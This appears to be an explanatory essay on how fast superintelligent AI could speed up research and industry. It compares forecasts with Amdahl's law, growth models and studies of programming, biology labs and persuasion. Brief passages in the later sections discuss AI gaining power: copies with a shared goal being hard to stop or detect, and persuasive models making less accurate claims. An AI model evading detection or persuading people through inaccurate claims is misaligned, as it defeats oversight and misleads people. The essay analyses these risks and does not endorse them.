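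Copying AIs would remove some familiar delays. A human expert takes twenty or thirty years to train, and one colleague with rare knowledge can hold up a whole project. Second Thoughts points out that a team of AIs could duplicate a colleague like that, along with its memories.

Copies would probably also think faster than people. In the scenario that Kokotajlo and Alexander defended on Patel's podcast, AIs doing research come to think at 50 or more times human speed, so they do about a year of thinking in a week. Alexander also expects a superintelligence to learn more from each example than people do, though humans currently learn more. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate very roughly that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood. They take this as a sign of how much AI could still improve, but nobody has yet shown how to close the gap.

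Adding minds brings less and less benefit. Patel recalled the saying that Napoleon was worth 40,000 soldiers, and remarked that ten Napoleons would not be worth 400,000. Researchers duplicate one another's work, so MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that 100 times as many researchers would make progress only about 30 times faster. Kokotajlo also assumes steeply diminishing returns in his forecast. He thinks a huge AI workforce would soon run short of computing power and of good judgement about which experiments to run.

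Copies also share their blind spots. Suppose N minds estimate something, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their answers leaves this share of the original error variance:

ρ + (1 − ρ)/N.

If the correlation between copies' errors (ρ) is 0.5, averaging the estimates of even a million copies removes only about half of the error variance. A crowd of people with different backgrounds might do better because their mistakes have less in common. Developers could train copies differently so that they share fewer mistakes, but the copies would then be less alike and harder to coordinate.

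Patel doubted that a million AIs would know how to run an organisation of that size. Humans took a very long time to invent the joint-stock company, and he guessed that AIs might need five years to build an efficient bureaucracy. Kokotajlo replied that at 50 times human speed, five years would feel like 250, long enough for empires to rise and fall. Alexander thought it would be like starting a business with a hundred identical twins who agree on everything and never betray one another. But Patel was worried about the AIs' know-how, not their loyalty. They get the equivalent of 250 years' experience only if they can learn from things that happen inside their computers. If they have to wait for a factory to open or a patient to recover, they get five years of evidence.

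### When thinking stops being the bottleneck

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei asks what would limit progress if intelligence were plentiful. He runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in optimistic answers. He borrows an idea from economists, who measure how much output rises when a business adds a little more labour or land. His example, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), is an air force that has run out of planes and gains little by hiring more pilots.

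The simplest way to put numbers on this is a formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a share f of a project's time, and thinking becomes s times as fast while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

1/((1 − f) + f/s).

Suppose thinking takes 60 percent of the time and becomes 50 times as fast. The project then speeds up by

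1/(0.4 + 0.6/50) = 1/0.412 ≈ 2.4.

Even infinitely fast thinking would raise this only to 2.5, because the other 40 percent still has to happen.

| Share of time spent thinking | Speed-up if thinking is 50 times as fast | Speed-up if thinking takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 34 | 100 |

Better thinking can also reduce the other work a project needs. If a wiser researcher gets the same answer from half as many experiments, the 40 percent becomes 20 percent and the project goes 4.7 times as fast. The Wright brothers' wind tunnel saved them work in much the same way. For a project like this one, choosing experiments well helps more than any further increase in thinking speed.

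This is roughly why Amodei rejects the idea that greater intelligence would add very little. He also finds it implausible that a superintelligence would transform everything at once, and expects mixed effects that vary by field. He thinks intelligence will gradually find ways around many of the obstacles, and guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. That is a tenfold speed-up, which in the table requires a project that is 90 percent thinking. Few medical trials involve that much thinking, so his guess depends on AI finding better experiments and on researchers running more of them at once.

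### Romans and robots

Patel used the Roman Empire to explain why he doubted a rapid transformation. He imagined the emperor Constantine learning that he needed machines to start an industrial revolution, and asking what to do next. Kokotajlo thought a new superintelligence would be in a similar position, with a good general plan but no practical experience. So they discussed whether visitors with such a plan could cut a 2,000-year wait to 200 years, or to 20.

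The 2,000-year wait is a misleading measure, because for most of that time nobody was trying to industrialise. Getting from Savery's pump to the first railways took only about 130 years, and for much of that time engineers lacked ideas more than materials. The visitors would already have the ideas, but they would still need ironworkers, roads, and people who could read a drawing, and each generation of craftsmen would have to train the next. So it seems quite possible that they could industrialise in 200 years, but very hard to believe that they could do it in 20. A modern superintelligence would have an easier task because it would start with working factories.

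Earlier in the conversation, Kokotajlo asked Patel how long a superintelligence would need to build a robot economy that could carry on if every human died. Patel hadn't worked it out but suggested 2040, about twelve years after their assumed starting date. Kokotajlo summarised the disagreement as ten years versus his own estimate of one year. Alexander, defending that estimate, gave only a 20 percent chance that events would move as fast as their scenario.

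The one-year figure came partly from the Second World War, when American car companies took about three years from deciding to make bombers to producing one an hour. Alexander and Kokotajlo guessed that a superintelligence could do something similar three times as fast, because it would make fewer mistakes and a government in an arms race would remove obstacles. A year later it would be making a million robots a month. Tesla made about 1.8 million cars in 2024, or 150,000 a month, so this would be nearly seven times its output, rather than about four times, as Alexander thought.

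MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a $100,000 robot could pay for itself in less than six months. If it replaced a worker paid $50,000 a year and worked five times as many hours, it would do $250,000 worth of work a year, against $25,000 in running costs. The estimate assumes that the robot can do the job, but they compare the dexterity of the general-purpose robots of 2025 to that of an extremely drunk person.

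They also give a toy example in which automated factories build more factories and their number doubles about every two and a half years. At that rate, growing 16-fold takes four doublings, or ten years. It would take only two years if the number of robots doubled every six months. Much of the disagreement between Patel and Kokotajlo could therefore come from how quickly each thinks robots can build the things that make robots, including mines and chip factories. Superintelligence would help with the designs, but construction would still involve physical steps that take time, such as letting concrete set.

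### The case for a century of progress in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse, who wrote for the research group Forethought, make a more general case for rapid change. They think AI will probably match human researchers within two decades, and then fit a century of technological progress into ten years. Their starting point is a standard economic model in which

growth of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4.

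S is research effort, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. The power of 0.75 reflects duplicated work, and the power of −2.4 means that new ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If research effort grows by 4 percent a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4/2.4, or 1.25 percent a year.

To make technology grow ten times as fast, research effort must first jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It must then grow by 40 percent a year to keep up with the rising difficulty. After ten years, research effort will be 21.5 × 1.4¹⁰, or about 620 times its original level.

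This treats research as pure thought. To allow for laboratories and experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse replace S with thinking^0.7 × physical inputs^0.3. The 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If physical inputs don't grow, thinking has to grow 620^(1/0.7), or about 9,800-fold, over the decade. They settle on 10,000-fold, taking 1,000-fold as the requirement for pure thought and multiplying by ten for physical limits. Their cautious forecast is that AI research effort will grow fivefold each year after it matches human effort, or about ten million-fold in ten years, which is far more than enough.

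The answer depends on how far thinking can replace experiments. In their model, more thinking always helps, however few experiments there are. Under Amdahl's law, experiments still take just as long when thinking speeds up. The table compares the two for research that is 70 percent thinking, without accounting for new ideas getting harder to find.

| Increase in thinking | Speed-up under Amdahl's law | Speed-up in MacAskill and Moorhouse's model |
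|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| 1,000-fold | 3.3 | 38 |
| 1,000,000-fold | 3.3 | about 1,400 |

The figures on both sides of the last row are hard to believe. With a million times as much thinking, researchers could surely find some way to need fewer experiments, but it's difficult to imagine chemists making discoveries 1,400 times as fast with the same test tubes. The model's figures come from economies in which thinking and equipment grew together, and nobody has tested it with one of them held constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge part of this problem in a footnote. If returns to extra researchers fall off logarithmically, a ten-million-fold increase raises growth only about thirteenfold, and they concede their case is then no longer clear.

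They also reply that researchers could reanalyse old data, use simulations, and spend the equivalent of millions of years designing the best possible experiment. Investors would also pay for many more laboratories, so physical inputs would grow too. These points make a large speed-up quite plausible. They also argue that slow fields can't hold back the average rate of progress, because rapid progress in mathematics and computing could make up for no progress at all in medicine. That may be true of the average, but it wouldn't help people who are waiting for a cure.

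### Why capability may not bring power

Faster progress would increase humanity's control over nature without necessarily giving the machines any power of their own. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who fear superintelligence too readily infer a system's power from its capabilities. People decide where to use a system, what it can control and who checks its work, and they tend to take a long time to do so. Factory owners needed about forty years to get much benefit from electric motors, because they first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them.

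Grace adds that an AI that can't vote or own property has a severe handicap, because its earnings go to whoever owns it. Its rivals would also have tools, so while an AI artist works far faster than a human painter of 2015, it may be no faster than a person with good image software. She doubts that people will readily trust systems whose aims they can't check.

Other people expect those restraints to weaken under competition. In Alexander and Kokotajlo's scenario, America and China each fear that the other will move first, so they let AI systems run special economic zones with few regulations. Patel thinks automated firms will beat human ones through ordinary business, which he considers more likely than a single AI outthinking everybody. One of his readers replied that thousands of nearly identical AI copies with a shared goal could be very hard to stop or even detect.

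Greater speed would give such minds an advantage over people, even where it didn't help them overcome natural limits. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that if technology advanced ten times as fast and people didn't change, it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Governments would then face strong pressure to let machines make urgent decisions.

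Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that AI will gain influence slowly. They give less reason to think it won't gain influence at all, since factory owners did eventually rebuild their factories around electric motors. A superintelligence wouldn't need to seize power if people had good commercial reasons to hand it over.

### What AI has changed so far

No experiment can test a superintelligence yet, but researchers have measured how existing AI affects people's output, and the clearest bottleneck is in programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared how much code programmers wrote with how much software was released. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent, but software releases rose by only 30 percent. Downloads didn't show a matching increase.

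Coding became 2.8 times as fast, but releases became only 1.3 times as frequent. If both figures describe the same programmers, Amdahl's law suggests that writing code was about 36 percent of their work. The rest might be deciding what to build, testing it and getting colleagues to agree. Some of the extra code may also have been worth little. The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor over the view that faster thinking brings equally fast progress. But the programmers still did much of the remaining work themselves, and the bottleneck would move if AI took over that work too.

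Results from laboratory work are similar. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted a series of standard biology procedures over eight weeks. Researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without AI chatbots, and both groups could use the internet. Four people with chatbots (5.2 percent) completed the core series, compared with five without (6.6 percent).

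The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically clear. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so it could have helped a lot or done slight harm. This supports Patel's view that practical skill is hard to get from text. It is much weaker evidence about experts, who already have the skill and might benefit more from good advice. The chatbots also dated from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since.

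The strongest evidence that minds can outperform human experts comes from persuasion. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford University found that AI changed more minds than champion debaters did. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

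This counts against the idea that humans are already close to the limit of persuasion, which matters because persuasion is a way of gaining power over people. But Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted only that AI wouldn't do much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. Giving a few pounds to a good cause costs a person very little, and they had specifically said that charity is a poor test because people often give willingly.

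In an earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and other colleagues tested 19 AI models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The most persuasive models packed their replies with factual claims, and they also tended to be less accurate. A chatbot can produce a dozen relevant claims in seconds, which no canvasser can do. This suggests that the advantage comes more from speed and a huge store of human writing than from deep insight into the listener. A listener with their own chatbot could check the claims just as quickly.
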